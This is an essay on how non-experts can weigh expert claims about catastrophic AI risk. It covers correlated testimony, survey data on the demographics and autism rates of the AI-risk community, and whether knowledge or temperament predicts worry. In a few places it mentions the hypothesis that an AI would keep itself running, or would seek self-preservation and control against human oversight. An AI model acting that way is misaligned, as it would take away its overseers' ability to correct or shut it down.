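Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, would leave the question to people who study society. Computer scientists, he told Georgia Tech, his university, often "aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He thinks they concentrate on how AI works, are overwhelmed by its success, and struggle to put it in social and historical context. In the subtitle of his 2025 article *Artificial General Intelligence*, he calls the idea an illusion that distracts from digital governance.

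Mueller also says that in four decades of studying information technology policy, he had never before seen people say that a technology would bring doom. This is also a reason to take the alarm seriously, though he may mean it as a reason for suspicion. The alarm would be easier to dismiss as habit if people in the field had predicted the end of the world every ten years.

Each of these groups knows about a different part of the argument. Machine-learning researchers can study by experiment whether training can leave a system with the wrong goal. Whether such a system could acquire money, allies and computers without anyone stopping it depends on banks, police forces and governments, which computer scientists have no special knowledge of. People who study catastrophic risks have thought more than the others about what probability to give to something that has never happened.

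An argument that needs all of these parts can fail at any of them. Mueller could in principle show that institutions would catch a rogue system in time, even if he knew little about how it worked. But if he merely asserted that training never produced the wrong goals, he too would be speaking outside his expertise. A listener will usually do better to ask each group about its own part than to choose one group to trust about everything.

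In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a subject. In his weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading people make of it, but may be wrong about the answers. Many people are experts on AI risk in the weak sense, including some well-informed sceptics. Nobody has yet shown that they are an expert in the strong sense on the main question, whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Weak expertise is a good reason to listen to someone, but little reason to adopt their probability.

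Even choosing the right kind of expert takes some knowledge of the subject. A listener who decides that AI risk is basically an engineering problem, and so ignores Mueller, has already taken a position on whether institutions matter. Even with a list of tests, then, a novice still has to learn something about AI.

### Counting heads

A novice who can't tell which experts are best may be tempted to count how many are on each side. Yampolskiy also relies partly on numbers. He defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and cites open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence of a consensus that AI needs safety work. But he lists the sceptics' claim that most AI researchers aren't worried among "biased objections".

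Goldman explains why the number of people who hold a view can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose Ann believes a claim and then Bob does too. The support Bob adds is measured by the probability that he would agree with Ann if she were right, divided by the probability that he would agree with her if she were wrong. If Bob always agrees with her, the ratio is 1 divided by 1, so he adds nothing. The same is true if he copies her 80% of the time whether she is right or not, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. He adds support only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

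Bob could do this by collecting his own evidence, or by listening to Ann's reasons, thinking of objections that had never occurred to her, and finding that her case survives them. So a machine-learning professor who read *Superintelligence*, tried hard to refute it and failed would count as a partly independent voice, while someone who liked the book and joined a reading group might not.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that going by how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement can be informative if they chose their guru with care. If forty people in your street go to the same dentist after trying the others, that is some evidence that the dentist is good, even if none of them knows anything about teeth.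 It is much harder to try out several people who make predictions about AI and compare how their predictions turn out.

Real groups usually lie somewhere between independent witnesses and clones, and a standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much their numbers improve accuracy. It applies when *n* people each estimate something and their errors are typically about the same size. The correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The variance of the average (a measure of how widely it tends to miss) is inversely proportional to *n* when errors are independent. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each person's error overlaps with those of the other *n* − 1.

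In another invented example, 1,100 people sign a statement, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. Dividing 1,100 by 1 + 1,099 × 0.1, which is 110.9, gives about 10, so the signatures are worth about ten independent opinions. Another million signatures of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation the total can never exceed ten. If the correlation were only 0.01, the original 1,100 would be worth about 92. A few signatories who reached the same view by a different route would therefore do more to make the statement convincing.

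Ten independent opinions can still be valuable. If each had the likelihood ratio of 1.125 from the earlier example, together they would multiply the odds by 3.2, slightly more than one person with a ratio of 3. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to averages of estimates, not odds. But a listener who treated all 1,100 people as independent would multiply the odds by a number with 57 digits, and become practically certain based on the opinions of people who would probably have worried anyway.

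The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, so we can't infer it from how much they agree. A thousand people who saw a fire will agree that it happened because it did. To discount the AI-risk community's agreement, a critic has to point to something that could lead its members into the same mistake, such as shared books or shared funders. A critic could discount the agreement of a thousand AI engineers who think the danger is nonsense on the same grounds, if they learned the subject from the same professors and own shares in the same companies. Goldman adds that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not expect a novice to side with creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

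### Which facts about a speaker count

Goldman's list does not mention a speaker's sex, wealth or diagnosis. Facts like these can matter only through something on the list. Wealth might give a speaker a financial interest. Agreement within a mostly male group would be weaker evidence if men tended to make the same mistake about machines, but someone would have to show that they do. Without knowing how accurate autistic forecasters are, a listener who learns that a forecaster is autistic has no reason to adjust the forecast up or down.

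Suppose a researcher tells a legislator that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. She can ask whether he worked the figure out himself or adjusted it to match his colleagues' figures, and what he would lose by halving it. She can also ask what else he has predicted, with dates, and whether he has ever become less worried about anything. She might reasonably trust him less on how Congress would react than on how AI models are trained. She can consider all of this without knowing about his social mannerisms, such as whether he makes eye contact.

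If all his answers were bad, she would be right to ignore his 10% estimate and go back to what she thought before she met him. But she would still have the argument he gave her, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. His bad answers might make her less sure of her reading of that argument, especially if she knows that clever talkers have fooled her before, and she might ask someone with different friends to read it too. If the argument is wrong, though, the mistake is in one of its premises or steps, and someone will have to find it there.

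## What surveys show about who the members are

Critics and defenders tend to assume that people who worry about AI are mostly male, technically minded and more likely than average to be autistic. Surveys support the claims about sex and technical background, at least for some groups. The evidence about autism is much weaker, and almost all of it concerns LessWrong readers rather than people who work on AI risk.

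Nobody has a list of members from which to draw a random sample, so the figures come from people who saw a questionnaire and chose to fill it in. The surveys also cover different populations, including LessWrong readers and effective altruists, many of whom do no work on AI.

### How male each group is

| Group | Year | People | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | about 125 | 84% |
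| Effective altruists | 2024 | 2,078 | 69% |
| Active effective altruists outside technical alignment | 2024 | about 250 | 60% |
| Experts on many kinds of AI risk | 2025 | 272 | 68% |
| LessWrong readers | 2023 | 558 | 89% by sex at birth, 76% by gender |

The figures for alignment researchers come from an organisation that does alignment research itself. It posted questionnaires on LessWrong and the EA Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. It reported almost nine men for every woman. That ratio leaves out about one respondent in fifteen who was in neither category, so men made up less than 90% of the sample.

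About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But a professor who works on alignment and never visits either forum had little chance of seeing the questionnaire. If forum readers are more alike than alignment researchers in general, the survey made the field look more uniform than it is.

MATS, the training programme for new researchers, replied with its own figures. Its winter 2023–24 round had 12 men for every woman among mentors and 4 among trainees. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 that winter to 2.6 the following summer. The surveyors then split their own sample at six months' experience and found a ratio nearer 5 to 1, apparently among the newest researchers.

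So newcomers seem to be less male than the people who teach them, though applicants may not become researchers, and two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Even a real change in recruitment would alter the field's overall make-up slowly. If a field of 100 people, 10 of them women, adds 40 men and 10 women, the share of women rises from 10% to only 13%.

Among 719 later applicants to MATS, mechanistic interpretability was the most male-dominated interest and AI governance the most female-dominated. A survey of technical researchers will therefore make work on AI risk look more male than a survey that also includes people who work on policy.

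The 84% share of men is high compared with the public but may be ordinary among people who study AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mention AI surveys in which 90% of responses came from men, and cite one of machine-learning researchers. Someone who trusts a warning less because most alignment researchers are men should be at least as wary of reassurance from machine-learning researchers.

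Saeri and colleagues put together a less male panel, with 272 experts from 37 countries, for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The panel's members are therefore experts on AI safety in the broad sense, and many of them may not belong to the AI-risk community.

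To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or after a colleague nominated them, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel volunteered or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. They also tried to recruit a varied panel, so the 68% reflects their recruitment as well as the make-up of the field. The panel was less varied geographically, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America.

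Among effective altruists, the share of men was 76% in 2014 and has stayed around 70% since 2018. Women make up a larger share of more recent recruits. The movement may now attract more women, or women may leave sooner, so that fewer remain from the early years. The smaller EA sample in the table excluded people who do technical alignment work, which may partly explain why it has the lowest share of men.

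It is also unclear how many effective altruists should count as part of the AI-risk community. Respondents in that smaller sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but expected other effective altruists to rank AI risk first. Researchers who run the movement's larger regular survey objected that, in their data, AI risk and global poverty received about equal priority, and that people who worked for EA organisations gave AI risk higher priority. The smaller survey asked how promising each cause was, while the larger one asked how to divide resources. If deeply involved members do care more about AI, an average for the whole movement is a poor guide to the views of members who work on it.

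### LessWrong over time

LessWrong has the longest series of surveys, but the people who answer have changed. *2012 Survey Results* reports that 10.1% of respondents were women. *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis* gives 11.9% for 2014 and 16.2% for 2016. By 2023 the share had fallen to 10.7%.

The 2016 bump probably reflects a change in the sample. That year's organisers also sought out the "diaspora", people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and groups, and 3,083 people replied. Only 13% of those who answered the question about LessWrong read it regularly, while 64% regularly read Scott Alexander's blog. The 2023 survey had 558 respondents, most of whom found it through LessWrong.

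Whether LessWrong has become less male depends on whether one counts by gender or by sex at birth. The share of women, including trans women, rose from about 10% in 2012 to about 15% in 2023, but the share of respondents who were female at birth was still about 10% in 2023.

The survey has continued, and *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited replies until January 2026, including from people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". Its organiser calls the demographic answers "our best view into who's using the site", which may well be true even though the answers come from volunteers.

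Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, attracts many more replies, with 5,975 people in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). About 5,500 of them let him publish their answers, so outsiders can check his analysis. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong survey, treats either readership as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. However, about a third of the LessWrong respondents in 2023 said that they were not members of the blog's community even in a loose sense. A bigger sample reduces errors due to chance, but the respondents are still volunteers, who may not be typical, and the survey covers blog readers in general rather than people who work on AI risk.

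### Race, money and politics

Rumman Chowdhury complained that communities concerned with existential risk skew white, male and wealthy. The surveys support her on race. About 79% of LessWrong respondents in 2023 were white and not Hispanic, and 75% of effective altruists surveyed in 2024 described themselves as white.

There is less evidence about wealth. Among the 277 LessWrong respondents who gave an income in 2023, the median was $60,000 a year and a quarter earned $20,000 or less, though many respondents were students. The 2024 survey of effective altruists did not cover income, but almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 in the world. "Privileged" therefore seems a fairer description of the members than "wealthy", though this does not apply to their funders.

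Conservatives are nearly absent. The 2024 surveys found 4 conservatives among about 125 alignment researchers and 2 among about 250 effective altruists. The effective altruism movement's larger survey put 4.5% of effective altruists on the right and 70% on the left. LessWrong is less left-wing, mainly because a quarter of its respondents in 2023 were libertarians. Only 2% of them were conservatives.

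Political leaning matters more to the complaint about uniformity than race or income does, because much of the debate is about what governments should do. If a plan for regulating AI has a flaw that a conservative would spot at once, the people who drafted it may have no conservative colleague to point it out.

LessWrong's readers have become more technical. In 2012, 38% of survey respondents worked or studied in computing, and about 3% were in AI. By 2023, the figures were 57% and 16%. Most respondents were still outside AI, and the 16% would include a programmer at an AI company who has no interest in the risks.

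### Personality

The 2024 surveys measured the five traits psychologists often use to describe personality: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism, which is a tendency to feel negative emotions. Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored higher than the general population on every trait except agreeableness, on which effective altruists scored higher and alignment researchers scored about the same.

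The 2012 LessWrong survey found almost the reverse of the pattern among alignment researchers, who tended to be anxious, organised and extraverted. About 450 people reported their personality test results as percentiles, which show what share of other test-takers scored lower. They averaged 61 for openness, 35 for conscientiousness, 30 for extraversion and 37 for neuroticism, so they tended to be calmer, less organised and more introverted than other test-takers.

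The two groups may really differ, since a job in research presumably suits organised people. But the surveys used different tests and different comparison groups. The 2012 survey compared LessWrong readers with other people who take personality tests online, and its author did not trust the results. The 2024 survey took its general-population figures from an earlier paper about the test, whose participants had answered under different conditions. Anyone who cites the 2024 survey to show that anxious people worry about AI should explain why the 2012 survey points the other way.

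People can also skip questions. In 2012, the 382 people who reported an IQ averaged 139, while the 378 who reported a score from a free online test averaged 126. *2012 Survey Results* defends the high figures on the grounds that college entrance scores implied about the same. Still, people who did badly on an IQ test have little reason to report it. In 2023, only 137 of the 558 respondents gave an IQ, and their average was 135. Most respondents may skip the question that people want to quote, which is also a problem for the figures on autism.

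### Autism among people who work on AI risk

No published survey appears to have measured autism among people who work on AI risk. The 2024 survey of alignment researchers reported on their personality, moral values, self-control and willingness to take risks, but not on autism. The figures people usually cite describe readers of LessWrong, and the best known are from 2010 and 2012.

Nobody has shown that autism is especially common among people who work on AI risk. This weakens the case of critics who attribute the fear of AI to autism, and of defenders who credit autistic people with seeing the danger early. It is hard to find out from LessWrong's own data how common autism is in this group, because only about 3% of respondents in 2012 were in AI of any kind. If they were as likely as other respondents to report an AQ score, they supplied about a dozen of that year's 367 scores.

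### The 2010 polls

In 2010 a LessWrong member wrote a post asking readers whether they had high-functioning Asperger's syndrome, with a link to a poll. Of the 82 respondents, 4 (about 5%) said they had a diagnosis. The member compared this with a rate of 0.36% in the general population. Another 4 respondents had no diagnosis but ticked all the diagnostic criteria in the poll. The member counted each of them as half a case and concluded that LessWrong had roughly 25 times the normal rate, although that method gives about 20 times.

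Respondents' own judgment is a poor guide to whether they meet the diagnostic criteria. Nearly half agreed that they had a "severe impairment in reciprocal social interaction", but someone who dreads parties may think this describes him, while a clinician would be thinking of people who can hardly hold a conversation. A reported diagnosis is better evidence, but a few people may misreport one, and with only 4 cases, one or two false answers would make a large difference.

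The bigger worry is that the poll may have mostly attracted people who thought they might have Asperger's, since it was about the condition and appeared at the bottom of a long post on the subject. One reader worked out how strong this selection effect would have to be to explain the result. Suppose 8,000 people saw the poll, the reader's rough estimate of the site's daily visitors, and 0.36% of them, or about 29, were autistic. If 14% of those 29 replied, and 1% of everyone else did, the poll would get 4 replies from autistic people and about 80 from others. This is almost exactly the result it had, even though autism in this example is no more common on LessWrong than anywhere else.

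Autistic readers would have to be 14 times as likely as other readers to reply. That difference is large, but not absurd for a poll that only about one visitor in a hundred answered. The same reader mentioned a blog's poll about sexual orientation. About 5% of respondents were gay when the question came at the end of an unrelated survey, and about 15% when the blog advertised the topic. If the Asperger's poll also exaggerated threefold, the true rate on LessWrong was about 1.7%, still well above 0.36%.

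The poll's author then asked people who had seen the original post without replying to answer now. *Aspergers Survey Re-results* reports that 186 more people did, and that the share with a diagnosis rose to 7.5% of all 268 respondents. If only people with a special interest had replied the first time, the later replies should have lowered the share. The author concluded that this bias was probably not distorting the results much.

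A reader pointed out that everyone in both rounds had chosen to open a post about Asperger's. The follow-up could therefore show whether people who answered at once differed from those who answered later, but not whether either group resembled the readers who skipped the post.

The follow-up does make it harder to believe that selection alone explains the result, though. About 20 of the 268 people had a diagnosis. On the earlier assumptions, there were only 29 autistic visitors, so more than two thirds of them would have had to reply, compared with 3% of everyone else. That would be a very high response rate for a poll at the end of a blog post. The explanation could still be right if many more than 8,000 people saw the posts over several days.

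These answers are strong evidence that LessWrong had an unusual readership if the usual rate of autism is 0.36%, but hardly any evidence if it is 1 in 36, the rate Robinson and colleagues give for autism as a whole. At that higher rate, about 222 of 8,000 visitors would be autistic, and only 9% of them would have had to reply, compared with 3% of the rest, to produce the same answers. That is a bias of about three to one, much the same as in the poll on sexual orientation.

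The true rate is probably somewhere in between. The poll covered diagnoses, and many adults who would qualify for one today did not have one in 2010. The polls show only that LessWrong had at least about 20 readers who reported a diagnosis.

### What to compare an AQ score with

The 2012 survey was better in one respect, because it was a general survey with an optional autism questionnaire. The average AQ score was 24.1, down from 27 in the first poll of 2010. One would expect such a drop if the title of the 2010 post had attracted high scorers. The 2012 median was 24, so a few extreme answers cannot account for the average.

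Even so, fewer than a third of the respondents gave a score. If the other 828 had taken the test and averaged 16.4, like the randomly chosen adults in the original AQ study, the average for the whole survey would have been 18.8. It could equally have been close to 24 if they skipped the test only because they were short of time.

Whether 24.1 is high depends on the comparison.

| Group | Average AQ score |
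|---|---|
| Randomly chosen adults | 16.4 |
| Women in a very large British sample | 19.0 |
| Men in the British sample | 21.6 |
| People in science and technology jobs in the British sample | 21.9 |
| Winners of the British Mathematical Olympiad | 24 |
| LessWrong respondents, 2012 | 24.1 |
| Adults with an autism diagnosis | 35.8 |

LessWrong's respondents scored 7.7 points higher than the randomly chosen adults, but only 2.2 points higher than the people in science and technology, a difference of about two answers out of 50. If scores follow a bell curve, the average LessWrong respondent would score higher than about 60% of people with scientific or technical jobs. The gap with men in those jobs would probably be even smaller, because men score higher than women and nearly nine in ten LessWrong respondents were men.

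The people in the British sample chose to take the test. Even the women among them averaged 19.0, well above the 16.4 of the randomly chosen adults, so the sample's scores are probably somewhat too high to represent the public. But LessWrong's scores also came from volunteers, which arguably makes the British sample a fairer comparison than the randomly chosen adults.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the questionnaire. One of its statements is about being fascinated by numbers, and another is about noticing patterns. A sociable mathematician will still agree with both and score two points. One LessWrong member guessed that statements like these account for two or three points of the difference between mathematical people and everyone else. If that guess is right, they could explain the full 2.2 points.

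Diagnoses give a less ambiguous comparison, though there are very few of them. *Mathematical Talent is Linked to Autism* reports a survey at Cambridge in which 7 of 378 mathematics students (1.85%) had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1 of 414 students in other subjects (0.24%). One more diagnosis in the second group would have halved the ratio between these rates. After adjusting for the sex ratio and the rate in the general population, the researchers estimated a three- to sevenfold increase among the mathematics students.

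The 7.5% in the LessWrong polls is still about four times the rate among those mathematicians. LessWrong may have had a higher proportion of autistic readers than a mathematics department. People interested in Asperger's may also have been more likely to answer a poll about it.

The 2016 survey asked about autism and other conditions, and separated clinical diagnoses from self-diagnoses. It found higher rates of autism, ADHD and depression than in the general population. It is better evidence than the 2010 polls, which people had to open a post about autism to take. But the general-population rates came from Wikipedia, and the survey did not compare respondents with other young men in computing. Another limitation is that most respondents were readers of other blogs.

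Autism is therefore probably more common among readers of LessWrong and related blogs than in the general public, but it is uncertain whether it is much more common than in other groups made up mostly of male programmers. Whether the same is true of alignment researchers is a guess. Some of them came from LessWrong, but research careers select for other traits, such as the ability to finish a paper and get on with colleagues.

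Adding a question about autism to the 2024 survey of alignment researchers would not have shown whether autism is unusually common among them. If 1 in 36 people are autistic, with four autistic men for every autistic woman, a group of 125 mostly male researchers would include about 5 autistic people. A count of 8 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. Detecting a moderate difference would require a survey of several hundred researchers, ideally recruited from organisations' staff lists rather than a forum. The survey should not mention autism in its title, and it should put the same questions to machine-learning researchers who do not work on AI risk.

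## Whether background or cognitive profile predicts worry about AI

A trait can be common among people who share a belief without having caused the belief. Most alignment researchers can write code, but nobody thinks that coding makes people afraid of AI. If male ambition or autistic traits produce the fear of AI, people with those traits should worry more than others who have heard the same arguments. Few surveys come close to testing this, and those that do provide more evidence about the effects of knowledge and question wording than about temperament.

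### People who know the vocabulary

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew some terms from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. The people who knew least about safety were the least concerned. One of the terms was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

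Learning about AI risk may make people more worried about it. On this reading, many sceptics have never encountered the arguments and would worry more if they did. Field leans towards this explanation, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But it may instead be that people who are already worried seek out the knowledge. Someone who is terrified of flying may know a lot about plane crashes, and we don't conclude that reading about them caused the fear.

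The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation probably came from the AI safety researchers in the sample. They made up about 9% of respondents, which seems to mean seven or eight people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Because safety researchers use terms like instrumental convergence in their work, they probably also knew this one much better than other respondents did. If so, they could account for more than half of the correlation.

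Field ran an experiment that might have separated the two readings. Each respondent read one randomly chosen text and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that left out existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the choice of text made no clear difference.

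This is weak evidence against the theory that knowledge persuades, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, and a five-minute excerpt would rarely change a professional's mind that much. A better experiment would use students who have to take a course on AI safety for an unrelated reason, such as a timetable clash, and ask them about the risk again months later.

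If learning about AI makes people worry, the AI-risk community may worry more than outsiders simply because it has read more, without any difference in psychology. But the worry may instead come first and lead people to learn about AI. Something else must then have caused it, which could be temperament but could equally be a friend or a news story.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 63% of people had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Worry is also hard to measure. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements.

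### What other researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it only a little.

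Grace and colleagues found that the researchers who had thought most about the subject were more worried. They point out the same difficulty as in Field's survey, that people may think about the subject because it worries them. Still, the result goes against the common dismissal that concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research. When some of the researchers were asked how far this was true of people's concerns, about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though they may have had the general public in mind.

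Researchers' backgrounds didn't predict worry in the ways critics might expect. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5%, so the survey offers no sign that working for a company makes researchers fear AI, which Chiang's theory about corporate culture might suggest. The survey doesn't test his theory about founders and investors. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, while those who studied in Europe or North America gave 5%. If the AI-risk community's largely Western background produced its fear, one would expect the Western-educated researchers to give the higher figure.

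That difference may be less impressive than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can move from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Small changes of wording have as large an effect. When Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI, instead of by AI advances in general, the median also rose from 5% to 10%, even though the general question covers everything in the narrower one. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates. A modest effect of personality would be hard to detect with such an unstable measure.

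The next survey in the series took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers' answers, and the median for the general question had doubled to 10%. Researchers' personalities can hardly have changed much in 14 months, so if their worry really rose, new arguments or events are a more likely cause than temperament.

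But the rise was probably much smaller than a doubling. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question's wording, and in 2024 the figure across three wordings was 51%. When that share moves from just under half to just over half, the median can jump from 5% to 10%, because few people give answers in between. The respondents may also have differed between the two years, since only about 10% of those invited replied in 2024, compared with 15% in 2023.

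Even researchers who think catastrophe is quite likely may worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said this of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, where only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

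### The public

People clearly don't need to share the AI-risk community's profile to fear AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that the firm Public First carried out for Politico in September 2026. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% saw a moderate risk. Most of this 63% presumably cannot program and have never visited LessWrong.

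Worry about AI is also common on both the left and the right. When people were grouped by their 2024 vote, 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk. The near absence of conservatives from the AI-risk community is therefore weak evidence of whether conservatives fear AI. They may be less likely to join effective altruism or do research in Berkeley.

However, the poll does not show how these people would compare with alignment researchers who had the same information. It took place within days of public warnings by current and former Anthropic employees and a call by the company's chief executive for slower development. Many respondents were probably reacting to headlines, so their worry depended on the testimony whose value is in dispute.

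People who know more about AI in general seem to be more optimistic about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Field, however, found that people who know more about AI safety are more worried. Both findings can be true, because knowing how to train a neural network is different from knowing the arguments about what could go wrong. The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

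AI experts may be optimistic because they understand how limited the machines are, because they tend to earn their living from AI, or because enthusiasm led them into the field. The Pew question therefore has the same problem of cause and effect as Field's, with optimism in place of worry. It is also about AI's overall effect, so someone who expects AI to raise unemployment could answer pessimistically without fearing extinction.

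The public probably worries about AI for different reasons than the community does, since the public expects less from the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) found that the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of its forecasts. Experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, for example, while the median member of the public said 10%. The community's core argument is alarming only if machines become very capable. Someone who expects slow progress but still thinks AI will destroy humanity must have another reason to worry, or hasn't considered the two beliefs together.

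### Whether it is a male fear

The Blaze asked Politico how opinions differed by sex and other characteristics, but had no reply by its deadline. Overall, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If half the respondents were women, and every man saw such a risk, then 26% of the women must have seen one too. The real figure for women is presumably much higher, since the men are unlikely to have all agreed. So the fear cannot be exclusively male, though men might still have it more often.

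If women turned out to be more worried about AI than men who know the same things, this would count against Pinker's theory of projection, but the community could still be mostly male because most of the people who could do the work are men. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers are men, and that 10% of the men and 20% of the women become worried enough to switch to alignment research. The new group would have 90 men and 20 women, making it 82% male, which is close to the 84% in the 2024 survey of alignment researchers.

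Pinker could answer that women fear AI for other reasons, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, and that only men imagine a machine seizing power. To test this, pollsters would have to ask separately about a machine takeover. They would also have to account for what people know. If men turned out to be more worried, it might be because more of them had studied computing and come across the arguments there, rather than because of a wish to dominate.

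Effective altruists would make a good test, because most of them have already encountered the arguments about AI risk. The movement's regular survey asks about members' gender and how they would divide resources between causes, so it can be used to compare how much priority men and women give to AI. The comparison would need to be between men and women with similar training. Somebody who can program may rate AI risk highly partly because they could help to solve it, whereas a doctor might reasonably give more weight to malaria.

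### Inside the community

In LessWrong's 2012 survey, only 13.5% of respondents chose AI as the most likely great catastrophe. The site's readers knew Yudkowsky's arguments about AI better than almost anyone, and those who took the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) test scored above the public's average. This suggests that the combination doesn't reliably produce a fear of AI.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents had to choose one disaster. A reader who gave AI a 20% chance and an engineered pandemic a 25% chance would have chosen the pandemic, though most people would call that reader very worried about AI. The result still counts against the idea that the site's readers were fixated on AI.

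People with similar knowledge can disagree about AI without having different temperaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes forecasters who disagreed about how soon governments would restrict AI. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions argued that a company's own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether companies may release it. Both groups knew about the same event but had different ideas of how governments behave. A forecaster's personality might influence which idea he finds natural, but so might his study of governments.

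Research linking forecasts with personality also has to check what the forecasters were predicting. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a reader welcomed a correction to one of the panel's results. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say that a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 was the closest match to what had happened, but the institute had presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. An expert who thinks his colleagues are excitable could give a high figure without expecting rapid progress himself. If anxious experts gave higher figures on a question like this, researchers would not know whether those experts were anxious about AI or just had a low opinion of their colleagues.

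### Testing autistic traits

Scott Alexander's survey of readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten, which covers conditions such as ADHD, could provide a first test of the claim about autism. An analyst with answers about autism and AI risk from the same respondents could check whether autism and worry about AI are correlated. In *ACX Survey Results 2025*, Alexander says he removed some sensitive answers from the public file and made others less precise, but he offers fuller data to people who say why they need it.

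If 5% of the roughly 5,500 people in the file were autistic, a comparison of those 275 people with the rest would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in worry of about 0.17 standard deviations. Finding no difference would therefore be fairly good evidence that autistic readers are not much more worried than the blog's other readers.

A pattern among the blog's readers would be poor evidence about everyone else, because of how people come to read the blog. Suppose that some read it because they worry about AI and others because they enjoy long, systematic arguments, and that autistic people are more likely to enjoy such arguments. Many autistic readers would then have come for the arguments, while a larger share of the other readers would have come because they worry about AI. Autistic readers would be less worried on average than other readers, even if autism and worry were unrelated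 in the wider population.

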